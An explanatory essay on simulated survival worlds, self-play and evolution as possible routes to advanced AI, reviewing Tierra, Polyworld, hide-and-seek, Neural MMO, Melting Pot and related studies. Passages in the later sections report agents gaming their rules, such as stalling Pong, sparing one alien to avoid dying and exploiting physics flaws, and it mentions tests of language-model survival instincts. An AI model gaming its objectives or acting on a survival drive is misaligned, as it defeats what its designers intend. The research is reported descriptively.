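# Survival in Simulated Worlds as a Route to Advanced AI: How It Would Work and the Arguments on Each Side

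## What a simulated survival world is and what is claimed for it

A survival world is a computer simulation in which several agents need limited resources to keep running and disappear when they have none left. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Most of these worlds are grids of cells, with food growing in some of them. The agents move about, eat, and in many versions fight or copy themselves. They often end up foraging, fleeing or preying on one another. Researchers call this behaviour life-like, meaning only that it resembles what organisms do.

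Simulated survival worlds developed within artificial life, the research field that builds systems with properties of living things, such as self-maintenance, reproduction and evolution. The computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field when he organised its first workshop in 1987. Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) write in *From Text to Life* that the field aims to understand life as it is, by imitating biological processes from the bottom up, and to build systems that would themselves count as life, whatever their material. Some researchers have also hoped that agents that must compete to survive would eventually become intelligent.

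### One time step, and an invented example

The simulation advances in time steps. At each step, every agent receives an observation, typically the contents of nearby cells and its own energy level. Its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions, selects an action such as moving, waiting, eating or reproducing. The simulator then carries out all the actions, resolves conflicts between them, subtracts the energy each agent used, adds energy to those that ate, removes those with no energy left, and lets food grow back.

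In an invented example of this energy accounting, agents A and B live in a corridor with one food source. Each starts with 20 units of energy. Moving one cell uses 2 units, waiting a step uses 1, eating a meal gives 10, and producing an offspring uses 50. The source holds one meal at a time, and a new meal grows five steps after an agent eats the old one. Only one agent fits in the food's cell. A starts two cells from the food, and B starts three cells away on the other side.

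Both head for the food. A arrives on step 2, having paid 4 for the walk, and eats. B has also paid 4 and is one cell short. If both now stay where they are, their accounts run like this:

| End of step | Energy of A | Energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 26 | 16 |
| 7 | 31 | 11 |
| 12 | 36 | 6 |
| 17 | 41 | 1 |
| 18 | 40 | 0 (dead) |
| 27 | 51 | – |
| 32 | 56 | – |

B starves one cell away from a working food source because A ate the meals and there was no other food. A gains 10 units from each meal and loses 5 while waiting, for a net gain of 5 per cycle. After step 27 it has enough units to produce an offspring, but doing so then would leave it with one unit, and it would starve on the next step. If it waits for the meal at step 32, it can reproduce and survive.

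Sharing could not have kept both agents alive indefinitely. Taking turns at the source would replace two waits per cycle with two moves, so the pair would use 12 units for every 10 they ate, and their joint store would shrink until one of them died. The corridor can support one agent with a surplus, or two for a while. B's best policy therefore depends on what A does, since waiting beside the food is fatal if A stays put but works very well if A wanders off.

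Published worlds use the same kind of resource accounting on a larger scale. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a grid of 30 by 30 cells where moving and waiting used these same amounts of energy and producing an offspring used 150. Agents could also give energy to a neighbour, or kill it and take what it had. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, made agents collect water, energy and biomass, on maps of up to about a million cells and with populations above 60,000. An agent that dies there drops what it was carrying, so its killer can eat the remains.

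### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

Suppose B attacks A and takes its energy instead of starving. The conclusions an observer can draw from this depend on how B acquired its policy.

The agents' behavior may have come from evolution. In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, Taylor (2014) lists what this requires: reproduction, heritable variation, and competition for limited resources that leads to natural selection. In Bejjani and colleagues' world, the first agents have neural networks with random weights (the numbers that determine what a network does), so they act more or less at random. An agent that has collected enough food can produce a child, whose network is a copy of the parent's with a little random noise added to the weights. Agents don't learn during their lives and nobody scores their performance, but networks that happen to make agents gather food are copied more often.

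In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical score called a reward, such as one point for every step it stays alive. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. Agents can learn this way without reproducing. Neural MMO, a game-like world that Bejjani and colleagues consider one of the most similar to their own, trains up to 128 agents at once for survival alone, with no inheritance between generations.

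In the newest method, a large language model controls the agent. The model has already learned to predict the next piece of a text by training on an enormous body of human writing. The agent reads a description of its energy, what is nearby and which actions are available, then writes its choice. Masumori and Ikegami's description did not give their agents a goal of survival, and an agent's notes to itself lasted only three steps.

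If B's policy evolved from random networks, its attack on A shows that the pressures of the world were enough to produce predation. That is evidence about competition and selection, although the designer supplied an attack action and decided that killing should benefit the attacker. If B learned by reinforcement, the attack shows that this reward and this training algorithm can produce predation. How much that tells us depends on how directly the reward encouraged killing. A reward for staying alive encourages it only loosely, while a reward for each kill would mean the designer had specified predation in advance.

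If B is a language model, the attack is very weak evidence about what survival worlds can create. Before the simulation began, the model had already learned from human writing, which is full of people and animals fighting over food. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour they saw to large-scale pre-training. Their world is still useful for testing dispositions the models already had.

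### Four early systems

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, complained that biology has a sample size of one, life on earth, and set out to create a second example inside a computer. The creatures in his system, Tierra, are short programs that copy themselves. Processor time stands in for energy and memory for space, and there is no landscape or food. Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, and released it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine he called the reaper began deleting creatures, broadly the oldest and most error-prone first.

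Copying errors then produced creatures that Ray had not designed. A single flipped bit could make a creature miscalculate its own length as 45 instructions, so that its offspring lacked the code for copying. Such an offspring was a parasite, unable to reproduce alone but able to run a neighbour's copying code. Creatures resistant to parasites evolved next, followed by others that used the parasites to copy themselves.

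Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began Avida in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Avida adopted Tierra's self-copying programs and gave extra processor time to those that performed certain calculations, so that they copied themselves faster. Adami told O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, that he wanted a system for experiments, comparable to the bacteria that the biologist Richard Lenski was studying.

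In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how random mutation and selection can build something complicated. They rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic functions, the hardest of which, EQU, compares two strings of bits position by position. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations produced more variants on average.

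The intermediate stages therefore mattered, and the experimenters had chosen to reward them. Taylor objects that the drive towards complexity in this experiment came from the list of rewards and not from anything the organisms did to one another. Lenski and colleagues had already answered the charge that the experiment was rigged, replying that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. Both points are valid because they address different questions. The experiment tested whether complex features can arise where simpler ones are useful, while Taylor asks where the drive towards complexity would come from if nobody wrote a list of rewards.

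Polyworld is the only one of these systems whose author openly had AI in view. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger (1994) wanted to see whether complex survival behaviour could appear without anyone programming it, to combine as many ingredients of real life as he could, and to begin exploring artificial life as a path to artificial intelligence. His agents saw a rendered image of their surroundings, had up to about 200 neurons wired according to their genes, and used energy for every action and even for neural activity. They could eat food or each other. Until a population could keep up its numbers by mating, the program could also breed new agents from those with the best scores for eating, mating and even just moving, so survival was not quite the only test at first.

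Some populations just ran straight ahead at full speed, eating and mating with whatever they met. Later ones slowed down to graze, fled from attackers, or circled their food. Such behaviour can be misread, as the group that Yaeger named "indolent cannibals" shows. These agents stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, killed them and ate them. The main advantage of this was having mates nearby, rather than getting food, and such groups still formed when Yaeger removed the food that corpses left behind. They had also been most common while an error in the simulation's energy accounting let parents produce offspring without giving up any of their own energy. Yaeger judged his organisms to be, at best, about as intelligent as the simplest forms of biological life.

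Epstein and Axtell built Sugarscape, the simulated world in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), for social science, not as a route to advanced AI. Each agent looks as far as its vision allows, moves to the spot with the most sugar and eats it. It burns sugar at its own metabolic rate and dies when it runs out. They wrote the foraging rule by hand, so the foraging itself was not a finding. They were interested in how the population behaved. Agents migrated when the world had seasons, formed separate "tribes" on two sugar peaks, and developed a market once a second resource, spice, was added. Masumori and Ikegami later modelled their world on Sugarscape, and *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses a version in which half the agents burn mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so they must trade to survive.

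### Three claims that need separate evidence

The boldest claim is that survival worlds can produce advanced AI. Natural intelligence came from nervous systems evolving in an ecology, so a rich enough ecology in a computer might produce intelligence again. OpenAI made a related claim in 2017 when it presented such worlds as stepping stones to general AI, and Bejjani and colleagues hope that enlarging a whole ecosystem will bring new abilities, as enlarging single models did. Lana Sinapayen (2019), in The Gradient's *Introduction to Artificial Life for People who Like AI*, went further and held that there cannot be AI without artificial life first. The language models of the following years count against that claim, since they learned mainly from human text and not in a simulated ecology. The weaker claim, that survival worlds are one possible route, could still be true. To establish it, someone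 would have to show an agent whose abilities came from the simulated world and are useful outside it.

Other people use these worlds to measure how far current methods fall short of animals. They put agents built with those methods into a world and see how much animal behaviour the agents reproduce. Yaeger had a similar idea when he hoped to move one of his organisms into a maze and run conditioning experiments on it. A poor result, though, could be the fault of either the method or the world. Polyworld's agents had seven basic actions, and Taylor blames that fixed list for limiting what could evolve. No method will produce an agent that builds a shelter in a world without building materials. A good result is also ambiguous if the agent is a language model, because it may have learned the strategy from its training text.

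The remaining claim is that survival worlds teach us about life and evolution. It has had the most success, but also some fierce critics. Ray told O'Neill that an eminent British evolutionary biologist had dismissed it all by saying "It's just not biology." The biologist Francisco Ayala objected that computers return only what one puts in. His objection seems fair when the programmer wrote the foraging rule, but much less so for Tierra's parasites, which nobody put in. Lenski answers that digital organisms really do evolve, so an experiment on them is an instance of evolution as well as a model of it. Ray concedes that no such system will explain why the dinosaurs died out.

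Success with one of these claims does little to support the others, as Avida shows most clearly. In the population they examined most closely, Lenski and colleagues could inspect all 111 genetic steps from the ancestor to the first program that computed EQU, a more complete record than fossils could provide. This is a substantial result for evolutionary biology, but the program is trivial as software, since the same team wrote one by hand that computes EQU in 19 instructions. Conversely, an engineer might produce a very capable agent with carefully chosen rewards and a hand-built ancestor, and biologists would learn little from it about how animals became clever. A world might also rank existing agents reliably without making any of them more capable.

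## How competitors make the task harder as they learn

In the corridor example, B's best policy depended on what A did. If both are learning, each one's problem changes whenever the other improves. The strongest argument for survival worlds as a route to advanced AI relies on this feedback loop.

OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) gives two reasons for expecting progress towards general AI from worlds where agents compete for resources. The first is a "natural curriculum", in which an agent's competitors set the difficulty. If they are copies of the agent, the difficulty always matches its skill. The second is that such a world has "no stable equilibrium", so even a very smart agent is under pressure to get smarter.

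The experiments behind the post were small. In one, four agents chased two others. The chasers learned to gang up on a single runner, and the runners learned to split up. Much of the post is about why this kind of training is difficult. The changing opponents supply the curriculum, but they also make learning unstable, because an agent's predictions about them go out of date. OpenAI addressed this by letting part of the training algorithm see every agent's observations and actions.

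### Letting agents set each other's tasks

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues worked the idea out in more detail in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They begin with one player placing black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once a learner has found it, there is nothing more to learn. When a second player is added with white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia.

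Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent that trains alone can become only as clever as its environment requires. To make it cleverer, researchers must keep building harder and more varied environments, which is about as laborious as designing video games. They call this bottleneck the "problem problem". Building one extremely hard environment does not solve it, because trial-and-error learning needs an occasional success to reinforce, and a learner almost never stumbles on a complicated skill by chance. The learner needs a series of tasks, each within reach once it has mastered the one before.

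A second learner can supply a series of new challenges. Suppose some prey learn to hide behind rocks. Running straight at them stops working, so the predators learn to search behind rocks, and then hiding there stops working. Neither side has to be curious, because each side's pursuit of reward changes what the other must do to get it. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", and they call the resulting self-made sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

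Crowding can also make the task harder, even when agents don't fight. In Malthusian reinforcement learning, groups of agents grow larger when they earn more reward. They then use up the resource that made them successful, and some of the agents have to find another way to live. Leibo and colleagues report that this pushed agents out of mediocre habits that single-agent methods got stuck in.

Cooperation can produce an autocurriculum too. For example, herders who share a pasture each gain by grazing one more animal, but all of them lose if the pasture is ruined, and one herder who holds back changes almost nothing. The group can escape this problem by punishing anyone who overgrazes. But punishing takes effort, and each herder would rather leave it to the others, so the group has a new free-rider problem. It may hire guards, but then someone has to watch the guards. Leibo and colleagues think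 such a series of problems could keep growing in scope and complexity. Their evidence comes mostly from human societies, with only hints from simulations, such as agents that learned to punish others for overusing a shared resource.

In *Multi-agent safety*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggests that agents rewarded only for gathering virtual food might work out the physics of their world, invent ways of communicating or form coalitions to gather more than their rivals. Researchers would care about those skills and hardly at all about the food. Ngo thinks human evolution is a very good reason to take this route seriously. He also notes that agents which played Go and StarCraft very well did not seem to have general cognitive skills, so facing a long series of opponents is evidently not enough to produce them.

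### Winning every round without getting better

OpenAI's second claim, that there is no stable equilibrium, is false as a general statement about competition, and even where it holds, it does not guarantee progress. Rock-paper-scissors shows both points. The table gives the score of the player who chooses the row.

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
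| rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first generation of agents always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. The second generation trains against the first and learns to play paper, which wins every game. The third learns scissors to beat paper, and the fourth learns rock to beat scissors. Each new generation scores +1 against the one before it, so comparing only neighbouring generations would show three improvements in a row. But every generation averages 0 against the full set of strategies. The fourth is identical to the first and would lose every game to the second.

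The game also has an equilibrium. A player who picks each move with probability one third averages 0 against any opponent. Once both players do this, neither can gain by changing, so neither is under pressure to get smarter. Leibo and colleagues accept both points. They expect competing learners to approach an equilibrium in games with few strategies, and they describe the circular case as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail".

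Suppose there is a fourth move, shield, that beats the other three. A learner that trains only against rock earns +1 from either paper or shield, so it has no reason to prefer shield and may go round the circle many times without settling on it. If it trains instead against an equal mixture of all the earlier opponents, paper earns 0 on average and shield earns +1, so the learner picks shield and escapes the cycle. Learning then stops unless the world contains a fifth move that beats shield.

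So cycling becomes progress only if agents must still cope with old rivals and the world leaves room for better strategies. Designers of self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, already keep old rivals in the training. According to Leibo and colleagues, successful versions of self-play use a large and varied set of earlier policies as opponents, as well as the latest one. Go and chess leave plenty of room for better strategies. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go from its own games, rediscovered several standard human patterns and later dropped some in favour of new variations. In a survival world, the room for better strategies depends on what the designers put in it.

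### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) reported the best-known test of the idea. It shows what competition can do without the pressures of survival, because the agents neither eat nor die. Up to three hiders and three seekers play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, and with boxes and ramps that they can move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders score +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. Nobody scores at the start, when the seekers have to stand still while the hiders prepare. Agents get no reward for touching an object.

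Six stages of strategy followed:

| Games played (approx.) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| from the start | both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | hiders | Push boxes together into a shelter and lock them |
| 100 million | seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and climb over the wall |
| 110 million | hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area first |
| 380 million | seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
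| later still | hiders | Lock every box before building |

Unlike the moves in rock-paper-scissors, these strategies build on one another. Hiders that lock the ramps away still need a shelter, and a seeker still needs a ramp to get onto a box and ride it. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps. But seekers can ride boxes because agents can push themselves along even when they aren't standing on the ground, which nobody had intended as a means of transport.

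Competition also directed the agents' exploration. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, a post about the same experiment, compares these agents with others rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely seen. The novelty-seeking agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, and they did less with the objects when the novelty reward took more information into account. This is good evidence for the autocurriculum argument, because both kinds of agent had the same boxes but only those with opponents built shelters.

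The agents needed an enormous amount of training for such a simple game. In the standard set-up, they took about 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the stage where they locked the ramps. When the team updated the policies from smaller batches of experience, agents in two of the settings did not reach that stage within the number of games allowed.

Baker and colleagues then tested transfer, the use of a skill in situations unlike those where it was learned. They compared the trained agents with the curious agents and with agents starting from scratch on five new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at three: locking a box and returning to it, locking boxes in a set order, and moving boxes to marked positions. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at counting objects. At building a shelter, which they had done for millions of games, they reached the same level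 as the agents starting from scratch but took slightly longer. These transfer results are the experiment's most discouraging for anyone hoping that such a world will produce general intelligence. OpenAI suggests that the agents' skills were too entangled with the game to reuse separately, and hoped that more diverse worlds would help, an approach DeepMind later tried with XLand.

An obvious objection, which Taylor also made to Polyworld's fixed list of actions, is that the designers' choice of movable objects limits the strategies agents can develop. Once the hiders have locked every box, the seekers have nothing left to try. Baker and colleagues concede this, calling the space of strategies "inherently bounded" and doubting that agents would go beyond the six stages. They also found fewer stages when they made the layouts less random. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which recounts the experiment,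 adds that the hiders always won in early versions because the play area had no edges. The sequence of strategies therefore depended on the designers adding a boundary.

A partial reply is that OpenAI did not know its world allowed some of these strategies, so the designers set the ceiling without knowing how high it was. Hiders even found that they could force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. But such surprises came as much from flaws in the physics as from the richness of the world, and they ran out. Researchers can raise the ceiling by adding more kinds of object. They are then doing by hand what the autocurriculum was supposed to do, although building objects is less work than building whole tasks.

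### Crowding and exploration

In Neural MMO, the game-like world that trains agents for survival alone, agents lose food and water at every step and start to lose health when either runs out (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021, *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*). The basic reward is −1 for dying and 0 otherwise.

To study crowding, Suarez and colleagues switched off fighting and trained populations capped at 4, 32 or 256 living agents for one day each. Agents in small populations lived on whatever grew near their starting point, while those in larger populations learned to roam the whole map for food that others had not taken. When the researchers put agents from small populations into a crowded world, many of them starved. This fits the natural curriculum well, but the comparison is flawed because all the agents in a population share one network, which learns from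 everyone's experience. Agents in larger populations may also learn more because the network receives more varied data.

With fighting switched on, agents trained with the same reward first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another, and then to attack computer-controlled characters that do not fight back and drop useful equipment. While the agents were learning to fight, their average lifetime fell even though they were becoming more capable, because each agent now had dangerous neighbours. This complicates the use of survival worlds to measure progress, since the most natural score, how long agents stay alive, can go down as they improve.

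Suarez and colleagues also compared the trained agents with simple hand-written programs, each in a world populated by its own kind. On small maps, the trained foragers lived for 132 steps on average and the scripted foragers for 252. On large maps, the figures were 356 and 3,224. A later fighting agent, trained with a more stable procedure, overtook the scripted fighter in the platform's skill rating. But the foragers had learned much less from competition than a programmer could write into a script using a standard path-finding algorithm. On the large maps, agents even got worse when trained for too long.

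Cooperation was even harder. When Suarez and colleagues put agents into teams of four, the agents learned nothing significant until the researchers forbade attacks on teammates and added a reward for attacking others. The teams then split into pairs to fight other pairs.

### Meeting strangers

Agents that improve together may be improving only against one another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests for this. A population first trains in a small game world. The researchers then put some of its members in the same world with agents they have never met, which were trained separately, often to have particular habits. No agent learns during the test. The first release had 21 worlds and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to more than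 50 worlds and 250 tests.

Agents with high scores in training often did badly with unfamiliar players. One of the worlds is based on the stag hunt, a game in which two players gain most by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Some agents there were trained to maximise the whole group's reward, and with two of the learning methods they scored about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own. In the tests, their scores fell nearly to the level of an agent acting at random. They had trained only with cooperators, so they had no defence against a player who took advantage of them. Agapiou and colleagues warn that, without tests like these, researchers may mistake agents' growing adaptation to one another for real progress.

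Selfish training is not always better. In a world where berries grow only if somebody cleans the river, only the agents trained for the group's reward did significantly better than chance. In a shared kitchen where players have to follow recipes together, no agent beat chance even during training. Beginners can have an easier contest when their opponents are beginners too, but two beginners who both need to get a recipe right have no such easy stage.

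Melting Pot also produced some of the best evidence in favour of the natural curriculum. To get a rough upper limit on the score for each test, Leibo and colleagues trained specialist agents directly against that test's opponents. In a team contest for a hill, and in a version of rock-paper-scissors that players win by gathering the right items, the specialists sometimes did worse than agents that had never seen the test opponents. Those opponents were too strong for the specialists to learn from, while the other agents had trained against opponents of similar skill who improved as they did.

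### A social path to human-like AI

On this evidence, agents learn well from competing with rivals for a while, then gain little more from it. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) largely agree, and in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* they propose simulating much more of social life.

Proponents of training agents together argue that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted the result, because the information was not there yet. As AI absorbs what humans have already written, it will run short of new data. A lone agent in a small world produces little, because it settles into repeating whatever works, and a model that trains naively on its own output gradually loses the rarer cases. Agents that share a world can keep producing new data because each changes what the others have to deal with. The success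 of language models is consistent with this view, since the text they learned from was produced by people competing and cooperating.

They concede that arms races alone eventually stall. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of strategies shrinks as the players become more skilled, and the few that remain beat one another in a cycle. So they would add other ingredients: crowding, which drives agents towards unused resources; lasting relationships, in which it pays to remember who cheated; competition between whole groups; and a language in which one generation can pass its discoveries to the next. They want the combination to produce "compounding innovation", where each invention opens the way to another. They say that existing multi-agent methods fail at this and that each ingredient alone has had only partial success. It is a conjecture that all of them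 together would do better.

Some of the biology that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite suggests that a world rewarding the success of groups might select for less intelligent individuals. When a group becomes tightly integrated, its members often become simpler, and the specialised castes of ants and other social insects have smaller brains. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty but treat human culture as the exception, since people can specialise without merging into a single organism. A designer would have to build a world where that exception arises, and nobody yet knows how.

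### Language models as opponents

Since 2025, the most encouraging results from self-play have come from language models. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models played noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker and a simple negotiation game against versions of themselves that kept improving, without being given any worked problems. Their reasoning also improved on tasks outside the games, most of all when they trained on several games. Different games strengthened different skills.

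Hide-and-seek mostly failed to produce this kind of transfer, which here came from much simpler games. Noughts and crosses is so small that a competent player soon has nothing left to discover. The most likely explanation is that the games exercised reasoning the models had already learned from human text. If so, *SPIRAL* is evidence that competition can improve an able model, but it does little to show that competition can produce one from nothing.

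Language models have also made the "problem problem", the difficulty of building enough tasks by hand, less pressing. *SPELL* (2025) uses one model in several roles to create its own training loop for understanding long documents, and describes related systems in which a model writes programming tasks, solves them and checks the answers by running code. Such a curriculum grows with the learner without food, rivals or a simulated world. The difficulty of building tasks was a strong reason to turn to interacting agents in 2019, but it is a weaker one now that a model can write many of the tasks itself, at least in fields where a program can check the answers.

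*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both built on pretrained models. The agents saw the world through generated images. After each round, they recorded in a playbook what had worked and what had gone wrong, and the next round's agents inherited and revised it. They were building shelters and using ramps within a handful of games. *AgentGarten* contrasts four rounds of learning with the millions that conventional reinforcement learning needed, and attributes the difference to the models' existing knowledge of tools. Baker and colleagues' seekers had to discover what a ramp is for, which took about 100 million games.

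## What evolves when survival is the only test

The agents in hide-and-seek and Neural MMO learned from rewards, though in Neural MMO the only reward was a penalty for dying. Natural selection works without rewards, as long as agents reproduce, pass on their differences and compete for limited resources.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents with policy X leave 1.05 surviving offspring each on average, and agents with policy Y leave 1.00. After 100 generations, the X line has grown about 131 times as much as the Y line (1.05¹⁰⁰). If the two policies started out equally common, more than 99% of agents now have policy X, even though nobody scored the policies and no agent improved during its life.

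Random mutation is a slow way to improve a neural network, because nothing indicates which of its thousands of weights to change. Reinforcement learning can use what happened at every step of an agent's life, while selection uses only how many offspring the agent had.

### Surviving a game without winning it

In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) took standard AI test problems, removed the rewards, and made organisms die when they failed. The organisms are small networks arranged in a row of cells, each playing its own copy of a game. At every step, an organism has some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. Organisms that live longer therefore get more chances to reproduce.

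In the simplest game, an organism dies when it lets a pole fall off a cart. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 organisms, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row. Evolution then stopped because no organism died and no cell became free.

In Pong, an organism died when it let the ball past its paddle. The population found a paddle position from which the computer opponent always returned the ball to the same spot, so neither side scored. In Space Invaders, shooting the last alien ends the game and the organism's life. The organisms learned to shoot every alien but one and dodge its fire. These solutions are creative, as Schmidgall and Hays say, but they also show a risk in selecting for survival. It favours whatever keeps an agent alive under the exact rules of its world, which can be quite different from the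 skill the designer intended.

Requiring organisms to earn energy made such tricks less common. Even so, a robot arm that gained energy by touching targets evolved to spin rapidly and hit them all. It moved slowly and precisely only after the researchers made movement use up energy.

### Writing fitness as a reward

If selection is slow, a designer might instead write down what it favours and train agents to maximise that. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this. They start from the view that natural selection acts on genes, with bodies as their carriers. An agent's reward at each step is therefore the number of living agents, itself included, weighted by the share of its genes that each one carries:

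reward of agent i = sum, over all living agents j, of (genes that i and j share ÷ total genes)

An agent with 32 genes and two living offspring, each sharing 16 of those genes, receives a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 per step if all other agents are unrelated to it. When it dies, it receives a final reward for all the future steps at which its genes survive, with later steps counting for less. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the two offspring live on indefinitely without reproducing, the final reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In practice, the training algorithm estimates this sum from the prospects of the agent's surviving relatives.

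The agents went through four eras. In the first, they learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. In the second, they became good enough at gathering food to reproduce, and they attacked the relatives who now filled the world. In the third, they spared their kin, and lifespans peaked. In the fourth, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. Neural MMO's penalty for dying would discourage this sacrifice, but a reward that counts genes encourages it, because the family keeps the food.

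Each agent could, however, see a number showing how closely related each neighbour was, so it only had to learn to use that number to recognise kin. In the world where these eras appeared, every child was also an exact genetic copy of its parent, and the behaviour improved through training, without mutation.

Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with a standard evolutionary algorithm, which tries random sets of weights and shifts towards the ones that score well. The families evolved by this algorithm moved across the map in a diagonal line, harvesting food that had fully regrown. This worked when they were alone, but families trained on the gene-counting reward quickly drove them to extinction. The comparison somewhat favours the gene-counting reward, because the evolutionary algorithm was not designed for worlds where the opponents also change.

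In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) combined the two approaches. Their agents inherit only a reward function, which has four weights for eating, moving, being near prey and being near predators. Each newborn starts with a random network and learns by reinforcement to maximise its inherited reward. Births and deaths then determine which weights spread.

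Prey often evolved a negative weight for predators, which works like fear. In two of the five standard runs, most prey instead evolved a positive weight for predators and a strong attraction to other prey, and they seem to have relied on staying in groups. Predators with larger mouths produced stronger fear, while stationary pits that drained energy produced none. So selection can set the rewards that Abrantes and colleagues wrote by hand, although the designers still chose the four things an agent could find rewarding.

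In a shared world, agents that also learn during their lives do not necessarily outcompete agents that only evolve. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) compared populations that only evolved with populations that also used reinforcement learning. The learners scored higher in training. But when the researchers froze the networks and let all the types compete at once, the winner depended on which trained copies they used and on the conditions of the contest. Three training runs for each type are too few to show which approach is better, but the results do show that a training score is a poor guide to which agents will survive.

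### A world with no score at all

The largest of these experiments, by Bejjani and colleagues at Harvard, used neither rewards nor learning. Its agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses a little water, which flows back downhill, and a little energy, which is lost. New energy grows slowly on biomass lying in the open. The total biomass never changes, and every agent's body requires a fixed amount, so a parent has to collect enough for a second body before it can have a child. Agents die from attacks by other agents, from running too low on a resource, or eventually from old age.

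All agents sense their own age, health and stores, and what is in their cell. Some also have a compass, and some of those can see the 7 by 7 patch of cells around them. There are nine actions: resting, turning left or right, stepping forward, attacking, eating each of the three resources, and reproducing. The networks have roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory, so an agent cannot remember where it saw food. Its stores still give it some information about its past, since an agent low on water has probably been away from the sea for a while.

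The researchers used square worlds 64 to 1,024 cells wide, starting with 128 to 32,768 agents. Each run lasted 2 million steps unless the population died out first. Runs in the largest worlds took 10 to 14 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers ran most set-ups four times.

### The miners on the beach

One of the maps is a beach, with sea on one side and land on the other. In a typical run without compasses on a map 256 cells wide, the agents that started on land died of thirst within 5,000 steps, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally one wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. By step 50,000 these deaths had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass there. The sea could support fewer and fewer agents because the material for new bodies was piling up where none of them could survive. By step 125,000 almost all the biomass was on land,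 and the last agent died around step 185,000.

The dead had also left plenty of food inland for any agent that could reach it and get back to the water. In the run where agents had compasses, biomass again collected on land and the population shrank at first. But around step 150,000, some agents began travelling back and forth between the sea and the deposits, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. By step 200,000 the miners had cleared the beach, and the population lasted until the end of the run.

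Here the agents changed the problem that others faced without competing directly, since the food the miners exploited came from earlier generations getting lost. The researchers designed a world where this could happen, but they did not reward going ashore.

The table gives the beach results, out of four runs in each case. A run counts as mining if biomass on dry land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

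| Width of world | Starting agents | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The compass made the clearest difference. Only one population without it learned to mine, and that was in the largest world. The other three populations there survived to the end without mining, but the simulation may have ended before they could learn. In worlds 256 cells wide, populations without a compass died out after 110,000 to 185,000 steps, and in worlds 512 cells wide they lasted between 280,000 and about 1.1 million steps.

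The 10% threshold also doesn't show how much the miners took, which varied with world size. Among worlds where mining occurred, land biomass fell by an average of 82% in the smallest, 45% in the middle size and 14% in the largest. One plausible reason is that a bigger beach has more land beyond the reach of an agent that must soon return to drink.

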